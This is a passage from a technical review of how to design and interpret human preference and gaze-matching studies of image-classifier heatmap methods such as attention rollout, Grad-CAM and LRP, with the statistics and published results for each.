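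| Relevance and gradient (Chefer and colleagues) | Yes | 14 × 14 patches, then smoothed | No | Standard vision transformers | Smooth, covering much of the object |
| AttnLRP | Yes in the formula | Single pixels | Yes | Standard vision transformers | Fine-grained, somewhat fragmented |
| PA-LRP | Yes in the formula | 14 × 14 patches | No | Standard vision transformers | Less fragmented, covering more of the object |
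| HiLRP | Yes in the formula | Single pixels | Yes | Standard vision transformers and most newer designs | Fine-grained, concentrated on details such as eyes |

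## Setting up a fair preference study

People can tell rollout, Grad-CAM and LRP maps apart by appearance alone, so the design of a preference study can determine which method wins. The wording of the question matters first, because raters judge the same maps differently depending on what they are asked.

### The question

Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021), in *Bounded logit attention*, compared their own explanation method with Grad-CAM. They told participants that two systems had assigned a dog to the same breed and that the maps showed which parts of the image each system had used, then asked, "Which system behaves more reasonably?" Participants were given both maps as true, so they could judge only plausibility, meaning whether the behaviour shown looked sensible. With this wording, a map that correctly shows a classifier relying on snow should lose, because relying on snow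 isn't reasonable.

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, asked participants, "Which heatmap provides the clearest and most accurate explanation?" A map can be clear but inaccurate, so these should be two separate questions. Participants saw the photograph with its correct label but could not check a map against the classifier. They were told to pick maps that helped them understand the class and that marked the relevant pixels without being too broad. "Accurate" therefore meant a close fit to the object. The instruction to avoid broad maps also puts diffuse ones, such as rollout's, at a disadvantage, even when the classifier used a large area.

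Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, asked about different qualities separately. For their dataset, PASTA, 24 trained annotators rated explanations from one to five on six questions. Two of these asked how much an explanation changed when the image changed. The other four were about the explanation itself:

| Question | What it measures | Mean rating |
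|---|---|---|
| Is it "consistent with how I would explain the predicted class"? | Plausibility | 2.83 |
| Can it be trusted? | Accuracy in intention, probably plausibility in practice | 2.82 |
| Is it easy to understand? | Clarity | 3.46 |
| Could people of any background and culture understand it? | Clarity, as guessed for others | 3.44 |

Average ratings of the same explanations differed by more than 0.6 points between questions. Annotators could not know the answer to the trust question from an image, a prediction and a map. The average trust rating was almost identical to the average plausibility rating, which suggests that they rated whether they agreed with the map instead. The rating scale encouraged this, since five stars meant total agreement with the annotator's own reasoning. Trust ratings had almost no correlation with perturbation-based measures of faithfulness (0.11 at most),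 and Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that humans cannot judge faithfulness.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an earlier experiment that checked people's readings of maps against an approximately known answer. The networks relied much more on the picture than on its caption. Fifty online workers looked at maps from two gradient-based methods and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. People who can't tell from a map what mattered to the network can't judge how accurate the map is.

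A study of rollout, Grad-CAM and LRP could ask participants separately which map is closer to the reasons they would give for the label and which is easier to read. It should not ask them which map is more accurate, because that should be tested on the classifier.

### The format and the raters

In a forced choice, raters see two maps and pick one. They don't have to interpret a rating scale the same way, and small but consistent differences show up clearly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compared maps from networks trained in different ways, and the two best received almost equal average ratings for trust, 3.14 and 3.08. When participants had to choose the most comprehensible map, 58% picked the first and 27% the second. Because the ratings measured trust and the choice measured comprehensibility, the format may not explain the whole difference. A forced choice also doesn't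 show whether the preferred map is good or only the better of two poor ones, but a short rating after each choice can provide that information.

Raters also need a way to say that they have no preference. Baumhauer and colleagues offered the option "equally reasonable", which made up 24% of the answers in one comparison. Without this option, indifferent raters have to guess, and many may favour the left or right side. Any study should also randomise the positions of the maps, as Baumhauer and colleagues did.

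Ranking all the maps at once is faster, but similar maps can split the vote. Prabhakaran and colleagues showed four heatmaps together, two of them from closely related methods, so people who liked that style had to divide their support. Participants could pick one or two maps, which eases the problem but makes the percentages harder to interpret. Three methods form only three pairs, so showing each pair separately takes little extra effort.

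If each rater sees every method, differences in taste largely cancel out and the study needs fewer raters. But raters soon notice the styles and may start choosing "the one with outlines" without looking at the image. Giving each rater only one method prevents this, but judgements of single maps are unstable. In early trials for *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023), showing one picture at a time led to widely varying answers that depended heavily on the order. For a preference study, it is usually better to show every rater all three methods, randomise the order of pairs and images, and check whether the first few choices differ from the rest.

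The choice of raters depends on who will use the maps. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, which measured task performance rather than preference. At least 62% recruited lay people, 9% experts in the subject of the images and 6% AI experts. Lay people can say why a picture shows a horse, but they can't interpret a breast scan, so their preferences there would mostly reflect how the maps look. AI experts may recognise Grad-CAM's blob-like maps and vote for them because they trust the method.

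Rating heatmaps can require expertise even when the photographs show everyday subjects. Prabhakaran and colleagues added simple categories to difficult labels, such as "Schipperke (Dog)", so that anyone could take part. A lay rater then looks for evidence of a dog, while the classifier has to separate this breed from dozens of others. A map that highlights only the ears might look incomplete to the rater even if it shows exactly what distinguishes the breed.

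### The images

If every image shows one object and the classifier is always right, a method can win by highlighting the object every time. Wrong predictions make this harder, because the map has to show why the classifier chose a class that the rater can see is wrong. Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) built one of the surveys in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* from such cases. For each misclassified animal, participants saw one map for the true class and another for the predicted class, and rated from one to five how well the maps justified the mistake. The nine methods' average ratings were close to neutral and to each other, ranging from 3.11 to 3.38, but individual ratings of each method varied widely.

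Raters must know which class each map explains. If the classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf and the screen shows only the label "husky", raters will judge the "wolf" map as if it explained "husky".

Images with two classes test whether the map follows the class. If a picture contains a dog and a cat, the study can ask raters which map better explains "dog" on one screen and "cat" on another. Rollout gives the same map both times, a weakness that isn't visible in images of single objects. The mix of images therefore affects which method wins overall. Suppose raters choose rollout over Grad-CAM on 60% of single-object images but on only 10% of images with two classes. If a tenth of the images contain two classes, rollout wins 55% of all choices. If half of them do, it wins 35%. Reporting results separately for each kind of image is more informative, and drawing the images at random within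 each kind prevents anyone from selecting flattering examples.

### The display

The same scores can look very different depending on how a program draws them. The studies in *How explainable AI affects human performance* used colour heatmaps, brightness, blurring, clouds of pixels, outlines and boxes, some beside the photograph and some on top of it.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of such choices with Grad-CAM maps that fitted the object imperfectly. Ninety participants saw the maps in one of three forms: a continuous heatmap, contour lines, or a mask that marks everything above a threshold equally. In each of 60 trials, they saw nine versions of one map, drawn with different thresholds or colour ranges, and selected all that captured the object well.

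When a map overlapped little with the object, showing it as a heatmap, contour or mask made hardly any difference to whether participants accepted it. For every increase of 0.1 in overlap, on a scale from zero to one, they accepted 0.8 or 0.9 more of the nine versions as heatmaps or contours, but only 0.4 more as masks. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between heatmaps and contours. They suggest that viewers can discount the dim parts of a heatmap, whereas a mask gives every part the same weight.

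Participants were also more forgiving of maps that spilled over the object than of maps that covered only part of it, accepting 3.6 versions on average compared with 2.4. This would probably favor Grad-CAM's blobs over LRP maps that mark a few details. Using one threshold for every method wouldn't make the comparison neutral either, because participants accepted spilling maps most often at higher thresholds, which trim them, and maps that were too small most often at lower ones. Participants were judging the fit to an object, not stating a preference, but people who prefer maps that fit the object will be open to the same influences.

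In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied colour scales. They proposed a model called CUE, which divides understanding an explanation into seeing, processing and interpreting it, and tested it with 455 online participants. Each participant saw 16 images with maps from one method (LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME) in all three colour scales: blue-white-red, the similar but softer Coolwarm, and Cividis, which is meant to suit people with colour vision deficiency. For each image, participants judged whether the classifier was right, then rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they could work.

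They judged the classifier correctly 51.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing, yet their average confidence was 73%. The colour scale made no significant difference to accuracy. It did seem to matter for how the task felt to the 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, most of them colour-blind. They were less confident than the others and found the task more effortful with every scale. Labarta and colleagues expressed the difference as a number that is zero when the groups match and one when every unimpaired participant does better:

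| Colour scale | Gap in confidence | Gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-white-red | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The gap between people with and without colour vision impairments was larger under the scale designed for accessibility than under plain blue-white-red. The tests compared these two groups within each scale, so they don't directly show that one scale is better than another. Accuracy was also so close to chance that the study was unlikely to detect an effect of colour on performance. A preference study should ask participants about their colour vision and test the chosen scale on the people who will see it.

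The usual displays of rollout, Grad-CAM and LRP differ in resolution, smoothing and colour, so comparing them needs care. Even scaling each map to its own maximum affects them unequally. If one pixel in an LRP map scores 60 and no other exceeds 3, the rest of the map appears at 5% intensity or less and looks nearly blank. Clipping the most extreme scores prevents this.

One solution is to run the comparison twice. In the first version, each method keeps its usual display, so a software designer can see which method people prefer without any adjustments. In the second, all three maps have the same 14 by 14 grid, smoothing, colour scale and overlay, and the LRP map shows only positive scores. If LRP leads in the first version but not in the second, people liked its detail or colours more than the regions it highlighted. The second version can't replace the first because matching the displays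 removes information that LRP provides.

### Control maps

Raters can prefer one method's heatmaps over another's without learning anything about the classifier from either. Control maps help test for this by removing one kind of information at a time while keeping the display the same. Each method needs controls that match the visual style of its own maps, mixed in with the real comparisons.

| Control map | What it lacks | What it means if raters like it as much |
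|---|---|---|
| The method's map for a different image | Any connection to this image | Raters respond to the style alone, or are not paying attention |
| A map of contrast and edges in this image | Any classifier | Marking whatever stands out is enough to please |
| The method's map from a network with random weights | Anything learned in training | The appeal comes from the image and the network's structure |
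| The method's map for another class | Evidence for this class in particular | Raters are not judging the reasons for this prediction |

Baumhauer and colleagues used the control in the first row, laying a map that their method had made for one image over a different image. Participants chose the real map 79% of the time and the control 6%. This shows that they weren't choosing by style alone or answering carelessly, but a map that simply outlined the animal would have beaten the control just as easily.

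A heatmap from a network with random weights is a stricter control, because it still comes from the right method and the right image. Some attribution methods still trace the object's edges when the weights are random. The randomisation test, covered in a later section, measures this without raters. Including these maps in a preference study shows whether people notice the difference. If people like maps from the trained and random networks equally, their votes cannot be evidence about what the trained network learned.

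Samuel and colleagues' class-specificity survey comes close to the control with another class. Participants saw maps for a network's four highest-scoring classes and picked the one for the true class. They were right 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM and 23.7% with FullGrad, which combines gradients from many layers, compared with 25% by guessing. Yet FullGrad had the second-highest rating of the nine methods for justifying errors, and the highest for focusing on the same parts of a bird across different photographs. Raters can evidently approve of maps without being able to tell which class they explain. Some of the wrong picks may not reflect flaws in the maps, since similar animals share features and their maps ought to overlap.

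Attention rollout produces the same heatmap whichever class is being explained, so it always ties with a control heatmap for another class. Reporting this as a property of the method makes more sense than asking raters to compare identical heatmaps.

If participants like a control map as much as the real one, that is strong evidence against reading anything into their preference. Preferring the real map is weaker evidence that their choice means something, because a program that outlined whichever object the label named, without using the classifier, could beat all three methods and the control.

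### Counting the choices

Suppose 40 people each make one choice between LRP and Grad-CAM, and 26 choose LRP. If people had no preference, each choice would be like a fair coin toss, and the probability of 26 or more votes for LRP would be about 0.04. An exact binomial test doubles this because Grad-CAM could have led by as much, giving a p-value of 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. The data are consistent with a true share for LRP of about 48% to 79%, a range that includes both a tie and a large lead. With 27 votes, p would be 0.04, and with 52 of 80, the same share as 26 of 40, it would be about 0.01. If LRP's true share is 65%, a study of 40 people has a less than even chance of reaching significance. With about 90 people, the chance would be about 80%.

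Recruiting more people reveals more about general preference than asking each person for more choices. Suppose four people make ten choices each, and three always pick the map with outlines while the fourth always picks the blob. Each person's first choice predicts the other nine, so 36 of the 40 choices add no information about what people in general prefer. Treating all 40 choices as independent, with 30 for outlines, gives p = 0.002, whereas counting each person once, with three of four for outlines, gives p = 0.63.

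Real raters fall somewhere between these extremes. If any two choices by the same person have a correlation of ρ, and each person makes m choices, the total is worth about

number of choices / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 40 people, 12 choices each and a correlation of 0.2, the 480 choices are worth about 150. Choices about the same image are also related, because a method that happens to produce a striking map there will win many votes at once.

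Published studies often treat repeated judgements by the same person as independent. Prabhakaran and colleagues had 43 people judge 20 images each, then applied a chi-square test to the pooled picks, although the test assumes independent picks. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports p-values below 10⁻⁷⁰ from an analysis of variance on its ratings, which suggests that the analysis counted every rating as a separate observation. A large preference may survive a proper analysis, but p-values like these exaggerate the certainty.

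The simplest remedy is to give each person one vote, for the method they chose more often, and run the binomial test on those votes. A mixed-effects model uses more of the data by estimating how much people, and ideally images, differ from one another. Zhao and colleagues used such models, with a separate baseline for each participant. For selections within the grid of nine, they also accounted for how similar neighbouring thresholds are, because each selection depends on what else is on the screen.

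Comparing three methods needs one more step, which is to combine the three pairs into a single ranking. The Bradley-Terry model gives each method a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose there are 30 choices for each pair. LRP beats Grad-CAM by 20 to 10 and rollout by 24 to 6, and Grad-CAM beats rollout by 20 to 10. To find the strengths, start with all three equal to 1 and update each one with

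new sᵢ = total wins of i / Σⱼ [30 / (sᵢ + sⱼ)]

LRP has 44 wins, Grad-CAM 30 and rollout 16, so the first update gives strengths of 1.47, 1 and 0.53. Repeating the calculation gives strengths in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. The model then predicts that LRP beats rollout in 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% of choices, which matches its 24 wins in 30 comparisons. Only the ratios are meaningful, so a strength of 4 does not show whether people find the map good. Ties can count as half a win for each side, or an extended version of the model can handle them.

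A single scale of strengths can hide a cycle. If LRP beats Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM beats rollout and rollout beats LRP, each by 20 to 10, the model gives all three methods equal strength, as if raters had no preference. Cycles can arise when raters attend to outlines in one pair and to coverage in another. Comparing predicted and actual wins for each pair reveals the cycle.

The basic model also treats every choice as independent. To check how stable the ranking is, one can draw a new sample of the participants at random, allowing repeats and keeping each person's choices together, and refit the model. The share of a thousand such samples in which LRP comes first shows how much its lead depends on who took part.

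## Which heatmaps people choose and rate highest

No study seems to have shown the same people maps from attention rollout, Grad-CAM and LRP and asked which they preferred. Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web in late 2026 found none, though they could have missed a thesis or a workshop paper. Two papers come close. Nishankar and colleagues ran rollout, Grad-CAM and AttnLRP on the same vision transformer, but they scored the maps automatically, without human raters. *There is More to Attention* (2025) also covers all three methods, but it compares their maps with records of where people look.

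The evidence on preference comes from studies that each cover one or two of the three methods. Most of it concerns Grad-CAM, which researchers often use as a baseline.

### The PASTA ratings

Kazmierczak and colleagues collected the largest set of ratings for their PASTA dataset, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They took 250 test images from each of four collections: indoor scenes, common objects and animals, a set of only cats, dogs and cars, and historic buildings in four architectural styles. They applied 20 explanation methods to seven classifiers. Fourteen draw heatmaps. The other six name concepts that counted towards the prediction, such as a wheel or a pointed arch, and annotators generally rated these lower than heatmaps. The 20 methods did not include rollout or LRP.

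Many of the methods work on several classifiers, which gave 46 combinations of method and classifier. For each image, annotators rated explanations from 21 of these combinations. The 24 annotators were aged 19 to 37 and all lived in India. They first received training in deep learning and explanation methods, and weekly meetings cleared up any confusion. Five annotators answered six questions about each explanation, and its score on each question was the most common of the five answers.

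The reported total of 633,000 ratings fits this design, since 21,100 explanations with six questions and five annotators each give 633,000. But according to the appendix, each annotator's task was 147 explanations. With 24 annotators, that would give only 21,168 ratings, about a thirtieth of the total. Reaching 633,000 would have taken about 4,400 explanations per annotator. One guess is that 147 was the size of one batch, since seven images with 21 explanations each make 147, and 30 such batches would come to about 4,400.

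The ratings reflect the taste of 24 people whichever total is right, but the total affects how meaningful small gaps between methods are. The average for each combination of method and classifier is based on about 460 explanations if the larger total is right, or about 77 answers to each question if the smaller one is. With only 77 answers, gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 points would mean little.

The table shows average plausibility ratings for eight of the heatmap methods. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B is a vision transformer. CLIP has an architecture similar to ViT-B's and classifies an image by finding the written label that best matches it.

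| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 3.50 | 2.28 | Not included |
| Deep Feature Factorization | 3.41 | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| Score-CAM | 3.32 | 3.19 | Not included |
| HiResCAM | 3.28 | 2.03 | 2.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.40 |
| EigenCAM | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| SHAP | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.14 |
| LIME | 2.51 | 3.00 | 2.75 |

FullGrad on ResNet50 had the highest rating of all 46 combinations. Grad-CAM ranked eighth of the 13 heatmap methods on that network, but was only 0.28 points behind. On ViT-B, FullGrad fell to tenth and LIME rose from last place to fifth. The rank correlation between the two networks was about zero, so a method's rank on ResNet50 does not predict its rank on ViT-B.

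#### Why the ratings fell on the transformer

Plausibility averaged about 3.1 on ResNet50 and 2.6 on ViT-B across the 13 methods. ViT-B may have relied on evidence that people find strange, in which case even a perfectly faithful map would get a low rating. Alternatively, the methods may work less well on a transformer. Kazmierczak and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that researchers may have developed many of these methods with ResNet50 in mind.

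The individual ratings support them. LIME and SHAP hide parts of the image and record how the output changes, so they work the same way on any classifier. People rated both methods' maps higher on ViT-B than on ResNet50, whereas those ratings should have dropped if ViT-B had used stranger evidence. Ratings fell more for each of the seven methods that use gradients, including Grad-CAM and FullGrad, than for any of the six that don't. This fits the difficulty of using gradients on a vision transformer, where a badly chosen layer leaves the patch tokens with no gradient.

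Grad-CAM's maps on ViT-B were still fairly easy to read. Their average rating for ease of understanding fell by only 0.26 points, from 3.67 to 3.41, while their average plausibility rating fell by 0.59. Annotators could apparently see what the maps marked but agreed with it less.

#### What the top rating rewards

FullGrad's maps on ResNet50 also stood out for changing little when the image was altered. Annotators rated how much the explanation changed after a slight alteration that left the classifier's prediction the same. FullGrad averaged 1.98 and Grad-CAM 2.22, where lower is better. Annotators also rated the change after a strong alteration that changed the prediction, in which case the explanation should change too. FullGrad averaged 4.03, one of the lowest scores in the study, and Grad-CAM averaged 4.65.

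FullGrad is steady, but its maps did no better than chance in the class-specificity survey by Samuel and colleagues. People may rate it highest partly because it highlights much the same region whichever class it explains.

Across the whole dataset, maps that changed less when Kazmierczak and colleagues added noise to the image tended to get higher plausibility ratings, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. Ratings were less strongly correlated with faithfulness or with how concentrated the map was. But gradient-based maps for ViT-B were often both less stable and less popular, so the correlation between stability and ratings may partly reflect the difference between the networks.

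The main result also depends on how the ratings are summarised. The paper's introduction names LIME and SHAP as favourites, but LIME has the lowest average rating of the 13 methods on ResNet50. The introduction's claim comes from counting how often each method appeared among an annotator's 12 favourites, which ignores the size of the gaps between methods. Anyone citing PASTA on human preferences should specify which summary and which classifier they mean.

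### Three questions, three places for Grad-CAM

Samuel and colleagues compared nine heatmap methods, none of them their own. Each of their surveys had 24 questions and drew 20 to 25 responses from people who knew machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods. All the maps came from VGG-16, a convolutional network that they trained once on 20 kinds of animal and once on 200 species of bird. Grad-CAM came first, fourth or last depending on the question:

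| Method | Picked the true class's map (chance is 25%) | Map justifies a mistake (1 to 5) | Maps focus on the same parts of a bird (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43.9% | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 35.8% | 3.15 | 3.92 |
| Plain input gradients | 31.7% | 3.26 | 3.79 |
| FullGrad | 23.7% | 3.36 | 4.51 |

The methods nearly tie in the middle column but differ widely in the other two. Grad-CAM's maps were the easiest to match to a class but seemed the least consistent across five photographs of the same species. These results may be connected, because a map that follows the evidence in each image will move around more than one that always covers the bird. It is also unclear whether a more consistent map is better, since the classifier may have used the beak in one photograph and the wing in another.

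Contrastive excitation backpropagation is closely related to LRP. At each layer it distributes relevance using only positive contributions, as LRP's alpha-beta rule does with α = 1 and β = 0. It then subtracts the maps of competing classes. The table is therefore the closest thing to a published human comparison of Grad-CAM and LRP. Grad-CAM did better on identifying the class, contrastive excitation backpropagation did better on consistency, and the two were level on justifying mistakes. However, the version in the survey highlighted broad regions instead of LRP's usual fine outlines, so the results are weak evidence of how people would react to a typical LRP map.

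DeepLIFT, another relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, passes contributions back through the network, measured against a reference image, and produces fine-grained maps. It scored 3.13 for justifying mistakes and 3.36 for consistency, both within 0.15 points of Grad-CAM. Respondents showed no clear preference on these two questions for fine detail over Grad-CAM's smooth blobs.

### When researchers test their own method

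Grad-CAM's clearest loss was in a study by Baumhauer and colleagues, who had developed the competing method, bounded logit attention. This method adds a small trainable module to a convolutional network. In their network, the module selects some of the 49 cells in the final 7 by 7 feature map, and the classifier averages only those cells. The heatmap shows the selected cells, all with equal weight.

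Sixty-two unpaid volunteers compared bounded logit attention with Grad-CAM on four images from each of three sets, which showed cats and dogs, dog breeds, and bird species. They judged bounded logit attention more reasonable in 71% of answers and Grad-CAM in 14%, and had no preference in the rest. Repeated answers by the same people can't explain such a large lead. Even if two answers from one person had a correlation of 0.2, the 744 answers would be equivalent to about 230 independent ones.

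The appearance of the maps may have influenced the volunteers' choices. Bounded logit attention led Grad-CAM by 57 percentage points, but it led L2X-F by only 31 (53% to 22%). L2X-F selects a fixed number of cells, so its maps look similar to those of bounded logit attention. The smaller lead could mean that L2X-F is better than Grad-CAM, but the volunteers may also have liked the firm, evenly bright patches that both cell-selecting methods produce. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't include a version of Grad-CAM displayed in the same style.

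Prabhakaran and colleagues tested MorphoSHAP, which divides an image into nested shapes according to brightness. It greys out many combinations of these shapes, estimates how much each contributes to the class score, and adds up the contributions at every pixel. The 43 participants preferred MorphoSHAP to the standard methods shown beside it. But the researchers, who criticise Grad-CAM and similar methods for diffuse maps without precise object boundaries, had told participants to avoid maps that were too broad. This in effect asked them to reward the quality that MorphoSHAP was designed to have.

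Such studies can favour the researchers' own method even if nobody cheats. The researchers choose the competing methods, their settings, the display and the wording of the question, and they already know what their own maps look like. They can also leave out a user study that went badly. Since Grad-CAM is the usual competitor, the literature will contain many reports of new methods beating it, even if most of them are no better.

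PASTA included CLIP-QDA, a concept-based method that Kazmierczak had developed with colleagues. Annotators gave it 2.20 for plausibility, the fifth-lowest rating of the 46 combinations. This low rating makes it harder to suspect that Kazmierczak and colleagues designed the study to favor their own work, which is one reason to give the PASTA ratings more weight than a win reported in the paper that introduces the winning method.

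### Medical specialists

In a study from Augsburg, 15 pathologists compared five methods, and Grad-CAM++ came out best. Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients differently from Grad-CAM so that it can handle several instances of an object in the same image. PASTA's annotators rated the two methods within 0.1 points of each other on every classifier, but tissue samples often contain many copies of the same structure, where the different weighting should help. The pathologists' verdict therefore favors this family of methods on tissue, but it can't be assumed to hold for the original Grad-CAM.

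Only *Artificial intelligence-integrated multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* reports people's judgements of rollout maps. Two senior retinal specialists reviewed a vision transformer's rollout maps of photographs of the back of the eye and a convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps of cross-sectional scans. For correctly classified cases, they found the patterns clinically plausible for every diagnosis.

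This doesn't show that specialists like the two methods equally. The maps explained different networks and different kinds of image, and the specialists didn't choose between them or rank them. They also had no weaker maps to reject. Rollout isn't class-specific, so its maps can't show the evidence for a particular diagnosis.

### Hints about LRP

Direct evidence on whether people like LRP is scarce. In the pilot studies by Alqaraawi and colleagues, most participants preferred LRP to LIME for its contours. Labarta and colleagues used both LRP and Grad-CAM but didn't ask which maps people preferred.

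Predicted ratings from Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest the opposite. They trained a program, the PASTA-score, to predict how annotators would rate an explanation. For plausibility, it predicted a rating of 3.15 for Grad-CAM and 1.85 for Guided Backpropagation. Like LRP, Guided Backpropagation scores single pixels and traces edges, so annotators might rate LRP's maps low too.

However, the program is only a rough substitute for people. On methods and images outside its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the most common human answer. A single annotator reached 0.84, although this figure is higher because the annotator's own vote counted towards the most common answer. It is still unclear whether people prefer LRP to Grad-CAM, and the answer may depend on how much they like outlines.

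### What each study supports

| Study | Raters | What it supports about the three methods | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazmierczak and colleagues (PASTA) | 24 trained annotators | Grad-CAM is about average among heatmap methods and more plausible on ResNet50 than on ViT-B | No rollout or LRP |
| Samuel and colleagues | 20 to 25 per survey, familiar with machine learning | Grad-CAM is best at showing the class and worst at looking consistent; a relative of LRP came second on both | Small surveys, one type of network |
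| Baumhauer and colleagues | 62 volunteers | People find firm, selected regions more reasonable than Grad-CAM's maps | The researchers' own method won |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | 43 participants | No ranking of the three; a shape-based map can please people more than standard ones | Own method, with instructions that suited it |
| Augsburg study | 15 pathologists | A variant of Grad-CAM suits tissue samples | Grad-CAM++ is not Grad-CAM |
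| *Artificial intelligence-integrated multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* | 2 retinal specialists | Rollout and Grad-CAM maps can both look plausible to specialists | No comparison between them |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues, pilots | Small groups | People like LRP's contours better than LIME's patches | No rollout or Grad-CAM |

### How far the rankings carry over

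Rankings of heatmap methods carry over poorly from one architecture to another. PASTA shows this for human ratings. Nishankar and colleagues tested eight networks with automatic measures and found that the order of methods on convolutional networks did not reliably hold on transformers. Rollout needs attention matrices, so any preference study of all three methods has to use a transformer, and Grad-CAM's record on ResNet50 or VGG-16 does little to predict the result.

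The automatic measures don't predict how people would rate rollout either. Nishankar and colleagues found that rollout's maps stay stable when the image changes slightly but locate the object poorly. PASTA's annotators tended to favour stable maps, but people who expect a map to cover the object would rate rollout lower.

There is less evidence on image types. In the surveys by Samuel and colleagues, people gave more correct answers for giant pandas, gorillas and tigers than for humpback whales, polar bears and rhinoceroses, averaged over all methods. A study with too few kinds of image could therefore make every method look good or bad. PASTA averages each method's results across photographs of objects, rooms and buildings, which could hide that a method does well on objects and badly on rooms. The medical studies used different methods from the others, so they can't show whether a ranking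 from everyday photographs would hold for tissue or retinas.

Agreement in PASTA was similar for men and women and slightly lower among older annotators, but the oldest was 37. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single annotator's match with the most common answer was 0.85 for plausibility and 0.73 for ease of understanding. A ranking by ease of understanding is therefore more likely to change with a new group of raters than a ranking by plausibility.

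## Which heatmaps match where people look or mark

Surveying people's opinions of heatmaps requires new raters for every new attribution method. Many researchers therefore record once where people look in a set of images, or which parts they mark as important, and compare any number of heatmaps with that record. They usually report the result as plausibility, although nobody judges the heatmaps themselves, as is also the case with localisation scores.

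### From eye movements to a score

An eye tracker records fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. Researchers blur these points into a smooth map of gaze density, often giving longer fixations more weight. Cheaper studies have people point with a mouse or draw around the parts that matter. Several scores then measure how well a heatmap matches the record:

| Score | What it measures | Good result |
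|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The sum of the smaller value at each position, after scaling both maps to add up to one | Close to 1 |
| Correlation | Whether the heatmap is above its average where gaze density is above its own | Close to 1 |
| AUC | How well the heatmap separates the most-viewed pixels from the rest | Close to 1 (chance is 0.5) |
| Peak height (NSS) | How far the heatmap rises above its average at the most-viewed pixels, in standard deviations | Well above 0 |
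| Overlap (IoU) | The area shared by the marked region and the bright part of the heatmap, divided by the area that either covers | Close to 1 |
| Pointing game | Whether the heatmap's highest point lies in the marked region | A hit |

These scores can disagree badly. Suppose a photograph of a dog divides into four equal areas, and two heatmaps distribute their scores over them as follows:

| | Head | Body | Tail | Background | Similarity to gaze | Correlation with gaze |
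|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | | |
| Sharp map | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Nearly flat map | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | −0.99 |

The sharp map's similarity is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 0.6. The nearly flat map ranks the four areas in exactly the wrong order but has the higher similarity, because a map that covers everything always overlaps somewhere. Diffuse maps such as rollout's therefore have an advantage on this measure.

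The overlap between a heatmap and a person's outline depends on the threshold above which a pixel counts as highlighted. If someone outlines a head and body of equal area, and only the head is above the threshold in the sharp map, the overlap is 0.5. Lowering the threshold to include the body raises the overlap to 1. The pointing game needs no threshold, but it uses only the map's highest-scoring pixel.

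### Rollout, Grad-CAM and AttnLRP on the same transformer

*There is More to Attention*, an October 2025 paper by researchers in Bordeaux, compared all three methods on a standard vision transformer. Its version of Grad-CAM used the last attention layer. One set of images showed Mexican buildings, which the classifier sorted by architectural style. For 284 of these images, there were gaze records from people who were also trying to identify the style. The other set contained 1,000 everyday scenes from SALICON, a dataset that uses mouse pointing as a substitute for eye tracking.

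| Match with people | Rollout, buildings | Grad-CAM, buildings | AttnLRP, buildings | Rollout, scenes | Grad-CAM, scenes | AttnLRP, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.647 | 0.567 | 0.551 | 0.647 | 0.673 | 0.716 |
| Correlation | 0.410 | 0.388 | 0.417 | 0.550 | 0.630 | 0.673 |
| AUC | 0.702 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.57 | 0.498 | 0.494 |
| Peak height | 0.791 | 0.219 | 0.730 | 0.205 | −0.035 | −0.053 |

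Rollout matched gaze best on the buildings by three of the four scores. The correlations are too close to rank, since they differed by at most 0.03 between methods but varied by about 0.16 from image to image. On the scenes, AttnLRP ranked first and rollout last by similarity and correlation, but the other two scores reversed the order.

The results for the scenes are hard to believe, because a map that follows people's attention across the whole image should also be bright where they looked most. On the buildings, rollout had a correlation of 0.41 and a peak height of 0.79. On the scenes, its correlation was higher but its peak height was only 0.21, and AttnLRP had a correlation of 0.67 but a peak height slightly below zero. The Bordeaux researchers attribute the low peak heights to scenes with several objects. But several objects should have lowered the correlations too, so an error in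 one pair of scores seems at least as likely.

They also tested faithfulness by adding or hiding parts of the image in various ways and tracking the classifier's output:

| Faithfulness | Rollout, buildings | Grad-CAM, buildings | AttnLRP, buildings | Rollout, scenes | Grad-CAM, scenes | AttnLRP, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.820 | 0.552 | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.515 |
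| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.345 | 0.414 | 0.315 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.312 |
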